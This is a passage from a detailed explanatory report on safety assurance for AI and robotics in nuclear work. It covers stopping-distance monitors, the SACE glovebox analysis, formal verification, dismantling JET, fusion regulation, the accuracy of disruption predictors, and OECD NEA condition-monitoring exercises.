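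The formula marks the edge of the safe region. Suppose the effective region covers the conditions in which the developers have tested the navigation, with the lights on and at speeds up to 0.8 metres per second. If the lights fail while the robot is 3 metres from the nearest object, it can still stop in time, so it is safe, but it may lose its way and miss drums. If the robot is moving at 0.8 metres per second half a metre from a drum, it is too close to stop in time, even though the navigation may be working perfectly.

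False readings can also make a monitor too strict. If the sensor takes ten readings a second and one in 10,000 wrongly reports an obstacle, the robot will stop without cause about every 17 minutes. Requiring two obstacle readings in a row before stopping would reduce this to once in nearly four months of driving, if the errors are independent. The extra reading delays braking by a tenth of a second, which adds 10 centimetres to the stopping distance at full speed. This method would not work in a cloud of dust, which can produce many false readings in a row.

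The monitor also relies on assumptions about the brakes and the distance sensor. If a wet floor reduces braking to a quarter of the assumed value, a robot that starts to respond 0.4 metres from a drum at 0.4 metres per second will hit it, although only at about 0.14 metres per second. The safety case therefore needs braking tests on the worst floor in the store, or a rule that keeps the robot off wet floors. The monitor should also stop the robot if the distance sensor fails or sends no reading.

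Stopping the robot may not end the danger. In the patrol scenario of Abeywickrama and colleagues, a safety controller slows the robot when the dose rate passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. In both modes, the controller ignores the operator's commands to prevent unsafe overrides. The robot then waits for somebody to recover it, possibly in the most radioactive place on its route. If the dose rate there is 10 mSv an hour, a worker who spends six minutes retrieving the robot receives 1 mSv. Elsewhere in the paper, Abeywickrama and colleagues describe the high-dose response as immediate withdrawal, which could avoid this problem but would require the robot to navigate when conditions are at their worst. A third possibility is to let the operator drive the robot out under a strict speed limit.

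### A containment strong enough for the robot

One of the two applications in the regulators' 2023 sandbox was a robotic glovebox for highly radioactive material. The participants considered either having a person drive the arms remotely while AI used force feedback in the controls to discourage collisions, or having AI carry out the whole task while a person supervised from a distance. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* reports that the participants did not think it possible to put a reliability figure on the AI component, and feared that trying to do so could encourage the wrong behaviour.

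The main engineering proposal for autonomous operation was to replace the glovebox with a containment that could withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. A navigation error could then damage the equipment inside but could not release radioactive material through a broken wall. The designers could also use a weaker arm or keep the walls out of its reach. The argument depends on what the arm is holding, because a wall that survives a blow from a gripper may not survive the same force applied through a cutting tool, and the participants expected the arms to handle tools.

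The participants also wanted conventional software to confirm each of the arm's movements. If the AI fails, the system should put itself into a safe state and give the operator enough time to decide what to do. They recommended freezing the algorithms and controlling any changes to them. Factory tests might not be enough, because lighting and temperature on site can affect the AI's performance. These findings came from an exercise and are not a regulatory position.

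### SACE and the robotic glovebox

University of York guidance describes SACE, the companion method to AMLAS, as a set of safety case patterns and a process for producing the evidence to fill them. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland et al., 2024) applies SACE to a RAICo glovebox with two robotic arms. The hardware was real, but the AI that would identify, cut, clean and package radioactive samples was hypothetical.

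SACE has eight stages, of which the first three do most to find hazards that come from the robot's own decisions.

1. The team defines the operating context, which includes the surroundings, what the robot can do by itself and the situations in which it will have to make a decision.
2. For each decision, the team lists the robot's options and compares the real situation with the one recorded in its software. Suppose that an arm is carrying an object. If the software wrongly records an obstacle, the arm stops for no reason. If it wrongly records a clear path, the arm hits something.
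3. The team writes safety requirements for the whole system to prevent the dangerous combinations.

In the remaining stages, the team derives requirements for the robot's parts, checks the design, manages hazardous failures, deals with operation outside the intended context and verifies the result. The team can use AMLAS for any machine learning components.

In one glovebox scenario, the arm keeps moving when its supporting frame is in the way. The impact could damage the frame and breach the containment, so Mulvana and colleagues require the arm to keep a safe distance from it. They note that this could lead to safety requirements for the machine vision. But the frame does not move, so ordinary limits on the arm's joints might be enough. In another scenario, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached and spreads contamination. A simple electrical check of which tool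 is attached could prevent this without AI.

Mulvana and colleagues similarly found that, across the project as a whole, automated behaviour could easily replace autonomous decisions in a significant number of cases. This may be the exercise's most useful result, because when engineers remove a decision, they also remove its branches from the hazard analysis.

The work was about 40 per cent complete at publication. The team had finished the first two stages and had narrowed the scope to four tasks because analysing the whole glovebox would have taken too long. They expected the AI safety case to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance, at least at first. They found no specific guidance in SACE on validating each stage's output. For the list of hazardous decisions, they relied on peer review, which may miss a hazard that none of the reviewers thought of.

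Mulvana and colleagues also say that a team must start applying SACE before choosing the hardware or building the system, because the analysis is supposed to influence the design. Yet they worked with existing hardware themselves and observe that few nuclear projects start from scratch. A site that wants to add autonomy to a robot it already owns may therefore have to change the equipment or restrict what the robot does.

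### Training an arm by trial and error

York's RAICo-funded AID project built a laboratory version of a related task. People have to remove contaminated objects from old gloveboxes, and the researchers wanted to know how to assure a robot arm that had learned to do this by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Learning this way may take a very large number of attempts, so the team trained the arm in simulation.

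*Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a mock glovebox with an industrial arm, a two-fingered gripper and a 3D camera on each side. The team printed imitation fuel pellets and made a "glass wall" to create visual problems for the cameras, then reproduced the set-up in Gazebo, a robotics simulator. In January 2025, the researchers demonstrated their progress to regulators and industry. By then, they were using the simulation to help the arm learn simple tasks such as identifying, picking up and moving objects (University of York, *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning*, 2025).

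The project's main safety product was a set of requirements. The researchers first asked how each function of the arm could fail and how serious the effects would be. They then used prompts to look for hazards in the software, particularly the learned controller. They used the results to derive requirements for the arm to classify and place objects correctly, handle them safely, complete its tasks reliably, and preserve the glovebox and the arrangement of its contents.

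The analysis assumes that someone has already disentangled the objects, which may be difficult in a glovebox full of old equipment. It also assumes that the autonomous system alone must ensure safety, without manual correction or outside sensors. This helps to identify everything the controller might have to get right. But the 2023 sandbox relied on strong containment for much of its safety, and a real project would have good reason to do the same.

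The team also applied AMLAS to the arm but had to adapt it, because the arm learns by trial and error and generates its data as it learns. Much of the evidence that would normally concern the data instead concerns the simulator, including how accurately it reproduces physics and how closely the virtual glovebox resembles the real one. In June 2025, Imrie and Stefanakos still planned to apply AMLAS more comprehensively. They do not report how often the arm succeeded or collided with something, so the project has yet to show that a learned controller meets the requirements.

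### Proving, simulating and testing

Formal verification suits a robot's decision logic better than large neural networks, and it can cover rare combinations of events that tests might never produce. Abeywickrama and colleagues modelled their patrol robot in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and checked the model with a program called FDR4. The safety controller's model has only 209 states. The checks confirmed that the controller cannot get stuck and always responds to the same events in the same way. Another check requires the robot to move at full speed when radiation is at a safe level, slow down at a warning level and stop at a critical level.

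These proofs apply to the model, so they do not show that the radiation sensor works, that the brakes stop the robot or that the installed software matches the model. The program checker that Anderson and Dennis describe runs the actual code, which reduces the risk of a mismatch between the software and the model. It still relies on the obstacle reports that the controller receives, and cannot check whether the obstacles exist.

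A proof can also be of the wrong thing. Abeywickrama and colleagues want to guarantee that warning-level radiation always switches their robot to its slower "Caution" mode. They write the property as:

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

Here *rad = 1* means warning-level radiation, *sw = 1* means Caution mode and *F* means "at some time". The property requires only that the two are certain to occur together at some point. A controller could satisfy it by responding to one warning and ignoring the others. Even a perfect controller would fail it if the patrol might never meet warning-level radiation. The check on speeds covers part of this gap, but someone other than the formula's writer should still compare the formula with the plain-English requirement.

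The same team uses a second tool, PRISM, to calculate probabilities, such as the chance of completing the patrol without entering a forbidden area. If each of four moves carries a 1 per cent risk of entering a forbidden area, the overall risk is about 4 per cent. If the true risk per move is 3 per cent, the overall risk is over 11 per cent. PRISM calculates reliably, but the engineers must get the risk for each move from another source.

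Simulation can cover many more situations than a laboratory, including dangerous ones, but it includes only the physics its developers put in. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris that researchers checked against 20 requirements. Some requirements appeared to be satisfied in simulation, but tests on a physical arm exposed its limitations. A glovebox arm could have similar trouble if, for instance, real pellets are more slippery than simulated ones.

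Physical trials include real friction, wear and sensor noise, but they take a long time. By the arithmetic used for the weld models, a team would need 2,995 approaches without a collision to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the robot avoids collisions at least 999 times in 1,000. At five minutes each, that is about 250 hours of driving, and the result applies only to similar obstacles, floors and lighting. Testing the brakes or a mechanical guard separately takes much less time, which is one reason to give them the safety role. Teams can also deliberately make the robot fail, which Imrie told an NDA forum in June 2025 he found invaluable for demonstrating an understanding of the system's behaviour.

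Runtime checking continues after the robot enters service. Software compares the robot's behaviour with a written rule and reports or acts on a violation. In the space debris project, the checks detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. Farrell and colleagues also describe a simulated warehouse in which researchers used the same kind of check to monitor the distance between an overhead robot and a person. A runtime check can respond to untested conditions if they lead to a rule violation, but it does not predict how often violations will occur. It is also of little use if the robot has no time or room to reach a safe state.

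Since each method leaves different gaps, the regulators at the 2024 workshop expected a combination of simulation, physical testing and real-world experiments. They also wanted evidence that the AI and the safety system are independent. The group that discussed the nuclear robot advised limiting the safety claims to the autonomous parts and using proven technology elsewhere. It pointed out that mapping errors could cause the robot to miss an inspection. A leaking drum could then go unreported, and collision tests would not reveal the problem.

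Abeywickrama and colleagues propose reusable patterns for inspection robots so that each firm doesn't have to start afresh. A pattern outlines an argument, such as a claim that the robot stops in time and the evidence that would support it. This can remind a team of something it might have left out, but the team still has to measure the stopping distance on its own floor. A copied pattern may also carry over a false assumption. For example, the nuclear robot at the workshop relied on the assumption that radiation levels would stay stable after it entered the room, which would not suit a store where workers move drums during the inspection.

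Patterns also make it easier for software to update a case. In the later patrol project, saving a changed list of PRISM properties automatically reruns the analysis and rebuilds the corresponding part of the safety argument. The researchers still link the RoboChart results by hand. They plan to reopen a claim automatically when a monitor on the working robot detects that an assumption behind the claim has failed, but they have not yet built those monitors.

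## Fusion: dismantling JET and predicting plasma disruptions

The Joint European Torus (JET) was an experimental fusion machine at Culham in Oxfordshire, where operators maintained it for decades with remotely controlled arms. It ran its last experiment in December 2023, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) is now dismantling it. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. JET was a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that used magnets to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their nuclei.

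UKAEA's chief executive told an industry forum in September 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated commercial fusion generation anywhere (Pipe, 2026, *UK aims to build on fusion research record to establish industrial base*). The AI systems in this section therefore either help to dismantle JET, an old experiment, or run on research machines, where they predict disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma.

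### Tritium and dust instead of a chain reaction

A tokamak cannot melt down as a fission reactor can, because it has no chain reaction. If the plasma cools or touches the wall, fusion stops. The UK Government's *Towards Fusion Energy* (2022) explains that the plasma in a power plant would contain at most a few tens of grams of tritium, with more in the coolant, the surrounding materials and the building that recycles the fuel.

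Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of 12.3 years. Its radiation travels about 6 millimetres in air and cannot penetrate skin, so it mainly harms people who breathe it in or swallow it. Tritium gas is 10,000 times less toxic than tritiated water, which the body absorbs easily. The other main hazard comes from neutrons, which make the structure around the plasma radioactive. Erosion turns some of the inner wall into dust that could escape in an accident, and the structure keeps producing some heat after fusion stops.

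The government compares the overall hazard with that of a large chemical plant. Its worst case assumes that every barrier fails and that all the released tritium is in the more toxic form. Some respondents to its consultation thought that such hypothetical accidents did not cover all the technical risks. The government accepts that each design will need its own detailed analysis. Much of the evidence came from UKAEA, which develops fusion machines, although the safety and environmental regulators agreed with the conclusion.

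### What a firm must show without a nuclear site licence

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates safety at fusion sites, and the environmental regulators control radioactive discharges and waste. The government decided not to require nuclear site licences for fusion because, according to the UK Government's *Energy Security Bill factsheet*, that regime was designed for sites with higher hazards. Section 156 of the *Energy Act 2023* exempts fusion energy facilities from this requirement. The section was not yet in force in late December 2023, but this division of responsibilities is older than the Act. The Environment Agency's *Regulating fusion* (2021) notes that the agency had regulated JET since it started operating, with HSE responsible for safety.

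| | Licensed nuclear site in England | Fusion site in England |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety regulator | ONR | HSE |
| Safety case | A licence condition requires one | No licence condition; general duties to assess and control risk |
| Test for safety risks | ALARP | ALARP |
| Test for discharges and waste | BAT | BAT |

ONR still has a small role in fusion because it regulates the transport of radioactive material by road, rail and inland waterway. Developers also need a decision that the benefits of fusion outweigh any harm to health from radiation. The UK Government's *Draft National Policy Statement for fusion energy generation (EN-8)* (2026) records that the company behind STEP, Britain's planned prototype plant, applied for this decision in December 2025 on behalf of the whole industry.

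A fusion firm that installed the shielded-cell camera from the earlier sections would have to reduce the risk to its workers as far as a licensed site would. No licence condition would require it to write a safety case, and ONR's inspectors would not judge the model against their principles for computer-based safety systems. But HSE would not accept the firm's word alone that the camera works. For major hazards, HSE expects a logical analysis that leads from the hazards to several layers of protection, and it lets the firm choose the measures. The firm could meet that expectation with claims, arguments and evidence, which would probably be easier than inventing another format.

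HSE has yet to finalise its internal approach to fusion and plans to do so during 2026–27, according to Sewell in *Charting a New Course for Fusion*. In September 2026, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* announced a guide to the relevant regulations and a formal process for developers to meet HSE and the Environment Agency early. STEP Fusion's *New UK Fusion Energy strategy maps path to commercial fusion* confirms that the prototype's designers already work with both regulators and that some parts of the plant are still being developed. An AI developer who wants to influence the plant's layers of protection should therefore raise the matter now, while designers can still add a conventional backup cheaply.

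### Dismantling JET

JET no longer runs plasmas, so the remaining hazards are in the machine itself. Tritium has soaked into the materials, neutrons have made parts of the structure radioactive, and the inner wall contains beryllium, whose dust is toxic. Workers have to remove, take apart, package and store the components. Salvador Pacheco-Gutiérrez, head of technology at RAICo, the robotics collaboration to which UKAEA belongs, expects fusion machines to leave far less radioactive waste than fission plants, most of it less active and shorter-lived.

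Human operators drive the robotic arms that work inside JET. The controls reproduce the forces on the arm, so an operator can feel when a component sticks. Rob Buckingham, who led UKAEA's robotics division and JET's decommissioning, described the system to NS Energy in 2023. His staff rehearse tasks in a digital model of JET that shows the robots moving in real time, and at the time they were adding radiation maps to it.

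Buckingham wanted a limited role for AI. He said people in regulated industries would use it for planning and then take back control, because law, regulation and insurance all depend on checks on how people behave. He gave no trial results and no examples of AI-generated plans that had been carried out at JET.

Engineers can then check an AI-generated plan before anything moves, but only if the digital model matches the machine. For example, an AI might propose an order for removing 40 wall tiles. If heat has welded one tile to its support and the digital model doesn't show this, the plan will be wrong and rehearsing it on the model will not reveal the error. A human operator would feel the resistance and stop, but an autonomous arm would need a force limit, and someone would have to show that the limit is low enough to protect the stuck tile and high enough to pull out the others.

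Robots have also worked autonomously at JET, though on inspection rather than dismantling. Researchers from UKAEA and the Oxford Robotics Institute ran a four-legged robot there for 35 days, and it navigated the building by itself. A trial of that length provides good evidence of how often such a robot needs rescuing. It provides little evidence about the risk of letting software cut or lift anything, because an inspection robot that takes a wrong turn usually only misses a reading.

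UKAEA does not appear to have published a safety case for using AI or autonomy to dismantle JET. One may exist internally, since operators seldom publish these documents. Until UKAEA publishes one, other firms can copy its equipment and working methods but not its safety argument.

### How a disruption begins

In a disruption, a tokamak suddenly loses control of its plasma. The heat escapes first (the thermal quench). The electric current in the plasma then collapses (the current quench), which puts large magnetic forces on the structure. Sometimes a beam of fast electrons forms and strikes one part of the wall.

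Research machines can tolerate many disruptions, and physicists often cause them by exploring operating limits. The international machine ITER, under construction in France, will be much larger and store far more energy. *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites a limit of less than 1 per cent for ITER's disruption rate at full power.

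A prediction model uses measurements that change as the plasma becomes unstable. Liu and colleagues use magnetic coils, which detect ripples in the field, and X-ray detectors, which show how the hot core is behaving. They also include the plasma current, the main magnetic field and two calculated ratios that indicate how close the plasma is to known limits.

One ratio compares the density with the Greenwald limit, above which tokamak plasmas tend to disrupt. The limit is the plasma current divided by the plasma's cross-sectional area. At typical currents on the two Chinese machines in the study, EAST and the smaller J-TEXT, a density of 6 × 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre is about 85 per cent of the limit on EAST but only 59 per cent on J-TEXT. A model trained on raw densities from one machine would therefore misjudge those from the other, and the ratio corrects for this.

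The other ratio, the edge safety factor, describes how tightly the magnetic field twists at the edge of the plasma:

q = 2πa²B / (μ₀RI)

Here *a* is the radius of the plasma's cross-section, *R* the radius of the ring, *B* the main field, *I* the plasma current and μ₀ a physical constant. Typical figures give about 3.0 for J-TEXT and 1.8 for EAST. In a plasma with a circular cross-section, a value below 2 normally means a disruption. EAST runs at 1.8 because its plasma is taller than it is wide, which the formula ignores. A model trained on EAST could therefore learn that 1.8 is normal, when on J-TEXT it would be a serious warning.

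### What happens after a warning

With an early warning, the control system can avoid the disruption, for instance by changing the heating or the shape of the plasma. In 2024, researchers at DIII-D, an American tokamak, demonstrated a learned controller that did this for one kind of instability. With less warning, the system can reduce the current and shut the plasma down in an orderly way. As a last resort, it can inject gas or frozen pellets, which make the plasma radiate its energy over the whole wall instead of burning one spot. Injection ends the plasma abruptly, so it reduces the damage from a disruption but does not prevent one, and would do little to meet a limit on the number of disruptions.

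Each response needs a minimum warning time. If the model takes 2 milliseconds to reach a decision, the injector takes 3 to open, and pellet fragments travel 6 metres at 300 metres per second, the fragments arrive 25 milliseconds after the measurement. A warning 10 milliseconds before the disruption would then be too late to help. Agnello, Brooks and colleagues (2026) say in *Challenges and opportunities for AI to help deliver fusion energy* that real-time control needs a response time of milliseconds or less, which rules out large language models.

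The available warning time differs between machines. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the time a magnetic disturbance takes to spread through the plasma, which is over 500 milliseconds on EAST and about 25 milliseconds on J-TEXT. They labelled the last 125 milliseconds before the current quench as the warning period on EAST, and the last 25 milliseconds on J-TEXT. Even a warning at the start of J-TEXT's period would leave the hypothetical injector described above barely enough time to work.

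The labels also end at the current quench, after most of the heat has escaped. A model could therefore be counted as successful for recognising the thermal quench itself, too late to protect the wall from it. Liu and colleagues report how many disruptions their model caught but not how far ahead, so readers cannot tell how many warnings would have been useful.

False alarms also do harm, because injecting pellets into a healthy plasma ends the experiment and subjects the machine to a sudden shutdown. In a power plant, it would also interrupt the electricity supply. Developers usually report the share of healthy discharges (single runs of the machine) that trigger an alarm, but this figure depends on how long a discharge lasts. The table assumes a model that raises false alarms at random, on average once every 100 seconds of healthy plasma.

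| Discharge | Length | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of J-TEXT | 0.75 seconds | 0.7% |
| Typical of EAST | 10 seconds | 9.5% |
| Long pulse planned for ITER | 400 seconds | 98% |

The same model would look excellent on J-TEXT but be useless on ITER. Before using results from a short-pulse machine, a firm should convert them to false alarms per second of plasma.

### Predictors that worked on familiar machines

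Researchers have trained neural networks to predict disruptions since the 1990s. At JET, a model called APODIS ran in real time after engineers had replaced the carbon wall with a metal one, although its developers had trained it only on data from before the change. Vega and colleagues reported in 2013 that it caught about 98 per cent of disruptions over 991 discharges, on average about 0.4 seconds ahead. Its false-alarm rate was about 1 per cent. The result shows that a predictor can keep working after a substantial change to its machine, but the machine's size, most of its sensors and the people running it had stayed the same.

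In 2019, Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang applied a deep neural network trained on data from DIII-D to JET. It recognised many disruptions on the new machine, and its predictions improved when they added a few disruptive JET discharges to the training data. This method is practical if the new machine can tolerate a few disruptions. However, ITER's operators want to avoid them from the start, and there will be no data from the machine before its first plasma, so its predictor will have to be trained on disruption data from other sources.

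### Training a model before the new machine has disrupted

Liu and colleagues tested the hardest form of this problem by treating J-TEXT as if it had never run. They trained their model on 2,093 discharges from EAST. On 200 unseen EAST discharges, 100 of which disrupted, one version of the model detected 90 disruptions and raised 7 false alarms. They then tested several versions on 1,596 J-TEXT discharges, 296 of which disrupted. The counts below are calculated from the rates they published.

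| What the model learned from | Disruptions caught, of 296 | False alarms, of 1,300 healthy discharges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled EAST data | 293 | 1,183 | 26% |
| The same, after practice on unlabelled EAST data | 234 | 728 | 50% |
| The same, plus simulated J-TEXT signals | 272 | 949 | 39% |
| The same, with the simulated signals adjusted | 204 | 585 | 57% |

The first version classified almost everything as a disruption. For the second, Liu and colleagues first trained the model to match the magnetic signals in 18 million short segments from EAST to the other measurements from the same moment. The model learned from this unlabelled data how a plasma's signals relate to each other, which cut false alarms by more than a third.

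Next, they used a physics simulation of J-TEXT to generate disruptions and calculated what the machine's sensors would have recorded. Adding these signals made the model worse at recognising healthy plasma, because simulated signals are cleaner than real ones. So for the final version, they kept the timing of the ripples in each simulated signal but replaced their strengths with averages from real EAST discharges.

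As in the ultrasonic tests on cracked pipe, accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that never predicted a disruption would be 81 per cent accurate. Only about one in four of the final version's alarms was correct, and it missed 92 disruptions.

The simulation also added less than the improvement from 50 to 57 per cent suggests. Much of that improvement came from raising fewer alarms of every kind, which helps the score when most discharges are healthy. If the second version had ignored one alarm in eight at random, it would have caught about as many disruptions as the final version and wrongly flagged about 49 per cent of healthy discharges, compared with 45 per cent for the final version. The simulated signals therefore brought a small but real gain of roughly 50 fewer false alarms across 1,300 healthy discharges.

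Accuracy may even rank the models in the wrong order. The version with 39 per cent accuracy missed 68 fewer disruptions than the final version but raised 364 more false alarms. If a missed disruption is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, the version with 39 per cent accuracy is better, assuming its warnings come in time. On ITER the ratio could be far higher. At 50 to one, every version in the table would do worse than a rule that shut down each discharge as soon as it began. No laboratory would run a machine that way, so a predictor this weak could not be a machine's main protection.

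### Whether simulation can replace the missing data

The simulated disruptions all began with impurities entering the plasma, but disruptions also have other causes. Liu and colleagues produced 12 training samples from each simulation by placing virtual sensors at 12 angles around the ring. This gives the model more to learn from, but the 12 samples all show the same disruption and should not be counted as separate ones. They compared the simulated sensor readings with real ones at two moments in a single discharge. The simulated X-ray signals had the right shape but the wrong strength, because the calculation had no data on impurities.

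It is also unclear whether the method would work before a first plasma. In the last step, Liu and colleagues adjust the model so that its internal patterns are similar for simulated signals and for what they call real experimental data from the target machine. If those data are J-TEXT signals, developers of an ITER predictor would have to wait for ITER's first discharges, though these would not need to include disruptions. A stricter test would finalize the model before anyone looked at the J-TEXT data.

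More simulations could help, but Liu and colleagues ran only a small number, which they attribute to the computing required. Agnello and colleagues describe neural networks that approximate the results of a plasma simulation about a million times faster. These networks could supply many more examples, but they are reliable only within the range of the simulations used to train them. A network trained on small, cool plasmas may produce convincing signals for a large, hot one but misrepresent what makes it disrupt.

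Liu and colleagues also review other ways to reduce the need for disruptions on the new machine. One is to train a predictor on the machine's early low-power discharges, when a disruption does less damage, and then use it at high power. This fits how operators would bring a new machine into use anyway. However, some causes of disruption may appear only at high power. In ITER, for example, fast helium nuclei from the fusion reaction will heat the plasma in a way that earlier data may not represent.

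Another approach trains a model on healthy plasma and treats anything unusual as a warning. The model needs no examples of disruptions, and its developers aim to use it from a new machine's first discharge. But almost everything is unusual on a new machine, so they retrain the model as data arrive, which conflicts with the usual advice to freeze a model before relying on it. A laboratory could use a frozen version for protection and run the retrained one alongside it, without letting it trigger any action, until staff had compared the two versions' alarms.

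### Knowing when the model is guessing

A model trained on other machines would be more useful if it could indicate when its predictions were unreliable. Agnello and colleagues warn that many AI models make overconfident predictions outside their valid range. Some statistical methods are designed to avoid this. A Gaussian process, for example, gives each prediction an uncertainty interval that widens as the input moves away from the training data.

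Suppose that engineers have one exact measurement, taken at a plasma current of 1 million amperes, and want to predict the result at another current. In a common form of the method, the remaining uncertainty, as a share of what it was before the measurement, is:

√(1 − e^(−d²/L²))

Here *d* is the distance from the measurement and *L* is how far the engineers expect a measurement to be informative. If *L* is 1 million amperes, the uncertainty at 3 million is 99 per cent of its original value, so the method correctly indicates that the measurement provides almost no information there. If the engineers set *L* to 4 million, the uncertainty falls to 47 per cent. They have collected no new data, and the uncertainty falls only because they assumed that a measurement is informative over a longer distance. With plenty of data they could estimate *L*, but data are scarce on a new machine.

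UKAEA already uses such methods for two design tasks, neither of which involves predicting disruptions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that software from the British company digiLab helps UKAEA staff choose which plasma simulations to run, which digiLab says can cut the number of runs from hundreds to tens. The software also helps STEP's designers decide where to put sensors that may be impossible to move later. In both cases, an engineer has time to question the result, and a poor estimate mainly wastes computing time or misplaces a sensor.

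A protection system must decide what to do within milliseconds, even when its model is uncertain. If it shuts the plasma down every time, a new machine may hardly run, but if it carries on, the machine is unprotected in exactly the conditions that nobody has tested. Operators could use the uncertainty earlier, when they plan the next discharge, and raise the power in steps small enough to stay close to the model's training data.

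They would also have to check that the estimates are right. If a model gives each of 100 discharges a 20 per cent chance of disrupting, about 20 should disrupt. Checking this requires disruptions on the new machine, which the predictor is meant to help avoid. Even if the method worked on another machine, its estimates may be wrong on the new one.

### Protecting the machine and protecting people

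Disruptions mostly damage equipment. A laboratory that loses a wall panel may face months of expensive repairs without anyone being exposed to radiation. If that is the worst that can happen, the predictor protects an investment, and the owner can decide how many false alarms and missed disruptions to accept.

People can still be at risk indirectly. According to the government's technical annex, a disruption can create dust, and the electron beam may damage the structure and cause a loss of coolant. Water leaking onto hot surfaces would turn to steam and raise the pressure inside the vessel, and could also react with the wall to produce hydrogen. Repairs can also put people at risk, because somebody has to handle the broken parts even if robots remove them.

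As with the cell camera, the predictor's role in the safety argument depends on what the firm claims for it. Suppose a plant without a predictor would have 20 disruptions a year, and one in 1,000 would break a cooling pipe inside the vessel. The operator would expect one leak every 50 years. A predictor that caught 69 per cent of disruptions, as the final version did on J-TEXT, would reduce this to one leak about every 160 years if the response to every warning prevented a leak.

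If the vessel and building can contain the leak safely, the operator doesn't need the longer interval to protect the public, and it can leave the predictor out of the safety case apart from showing that a false alarm does no harm. If it does need the interval, the predictor becomes a safety function, and the operator has to justify the 69 per cent figure for a machine on which nobody has measured it. The operator would probably do better to strengthen the pipe or add a valve that limits the leak, because engineers can test either without causing a disruption.

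The government's worst case follows the first route, because it assumes complete loss of confinement whatever the cause and assumes no benefit from a predictor. No public safety case appears to rely on AI disruption prediction to protect people. A firm writing the first such case would need detection rates, warning times, false alarms per second of plasma, and results from a machine that the developers had not seen.

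## Operating reactors: condition monitoring and document assistants

Owners of operating reactors want AI to help them handle constant sensor readings and large amounts of paperwork. The main public exercises on assuring AI for condition monitoring concern hypothetical systems. Language models that search plant records are already available to American nuclear plants, and US government laboratories have tried using such models to draft safety documents.

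### Watching a whole plant for faults

In 2025 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) began RegLab, an international version of the British sandboxes. It uses hypothetical but representative applications (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*). About 30 regulators, plant operators, suppliers and technologists met in Toronto that October for the first exercise. According to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, they considered an AI system that monitors real-time data from many sensors and identifies behaviour that operators don't expect.

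*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes how participants developed the use case and a mock case from an initial problem statement, then examined both in two workshops. The mock case covered safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (measures that keep nuclear material out of weapons).

The use case had four aims, which would need very different safety cases. The aims in this table come from the NEA, and the other entries are illustrations.

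| Aim | What could happen if the AI misses a fault | What the safety case would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Detect plant faults early | The existing alarms respond later, as they do now | The AI does not interfere with the alarms or distract staff |
| Understand and manage risk as the plant changes | Staff take a pump out of service when its backup is weak | Staff check the backup in another way |
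| Schedule maintenance according to risk | A worn part stays in service too long | The AI recognises wear, or a maximum interval limits the delay |
| Justify operating closer to the plant's limits | The plant has less margin to absorb the error | The AI's estimates are accurate enough to replace the lost margin |

Suppose a component must stay below 350 degrees Celsius and engineers can estimate its temperature only to within 20 degrees, so they keep the estimate at or below 330. A model accurate to within 5 degrees would let them run at 345 and produce more power. If a drifting sensor then makes the estimate 12 degrees too low, the component reaches 357, whereas under the old rule it would have reached only 342.

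For this purpose, participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. They suggested checking the AI's output against rule-based software or a physics model, or using the AI only to supplement conventional analysis. But if the conventional estimate is accurate only to within 20 degrees, the operator can't use it to confirm that 345 degrees is safe. To gain the extra 15 degrees, the operator has to rely on the AI or find a better conventional method.

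American companies are already working on predicting margins. Nuclear News' *ANS Winter Conference* reports that Blue Wave AI Labs, Constellation and Southern Nuclear won an international award in 2025 for an AI application that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors. These limits restrict how hard operators can run the fuel.

### What an explanation can support

The OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes explainability and data assurance as the two main challenges. Participants wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a measurable, auditable form.

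Suppose, for example, that the hot water in a heat exchanger loses 8.4 megawatts, while readings on the other side imply that the cooler water gains 9.2. An alert that reads only "unusual behaviour, sensor 14" gives an engineer little to check, but one that includes both figures points to a faulty reading, because the cooler water cannot gain more heat than the hot water loses. If 100 kilograms of cooler water a second should warm by 20 degrees, an outlet thermometer reading 2 degrees too high would account for the difference.

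Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing* describes PRO-AID, a tool that combines physical principles with plant data. It can detect biased sensors and cooling failures early, and the laboratory has tested it in an experimental facility.

The RegLab participants concluded that explainability alone is insufficient where the safety implications are high. One reason is that explanations come only with alerts, so staff get no explanation when the AI misses a fault. Explanations can help staff reject false alerts, but the plant still needs its ordinary alarms and inspections to catch missed faults.

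Even good explanations take time to read. If the AI checks 2,000 sensors every minute and wrongly reports one reading in a million, staff receive about three false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about half an hour. If the AI wrongly reports one reading in 100,000, the reviews take almost five hours a day. At that higher rate, a plant with one genuine early fault a month would have that alert mixed in with more than 850 false ones, and staff could easily dismiss it too.

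Participants also wanted representative, well-governed and independently verified data. A reactor that runs steadily for years supplies millions of readings at full power, but far fewer from start-ups and very few from serious faults. Participants proposed tight boundaries to stop the AI being used outside the conditions it was trained on. Such a boundary might switch off the AI's advice during start-up, so the safety case could not rely on it then.

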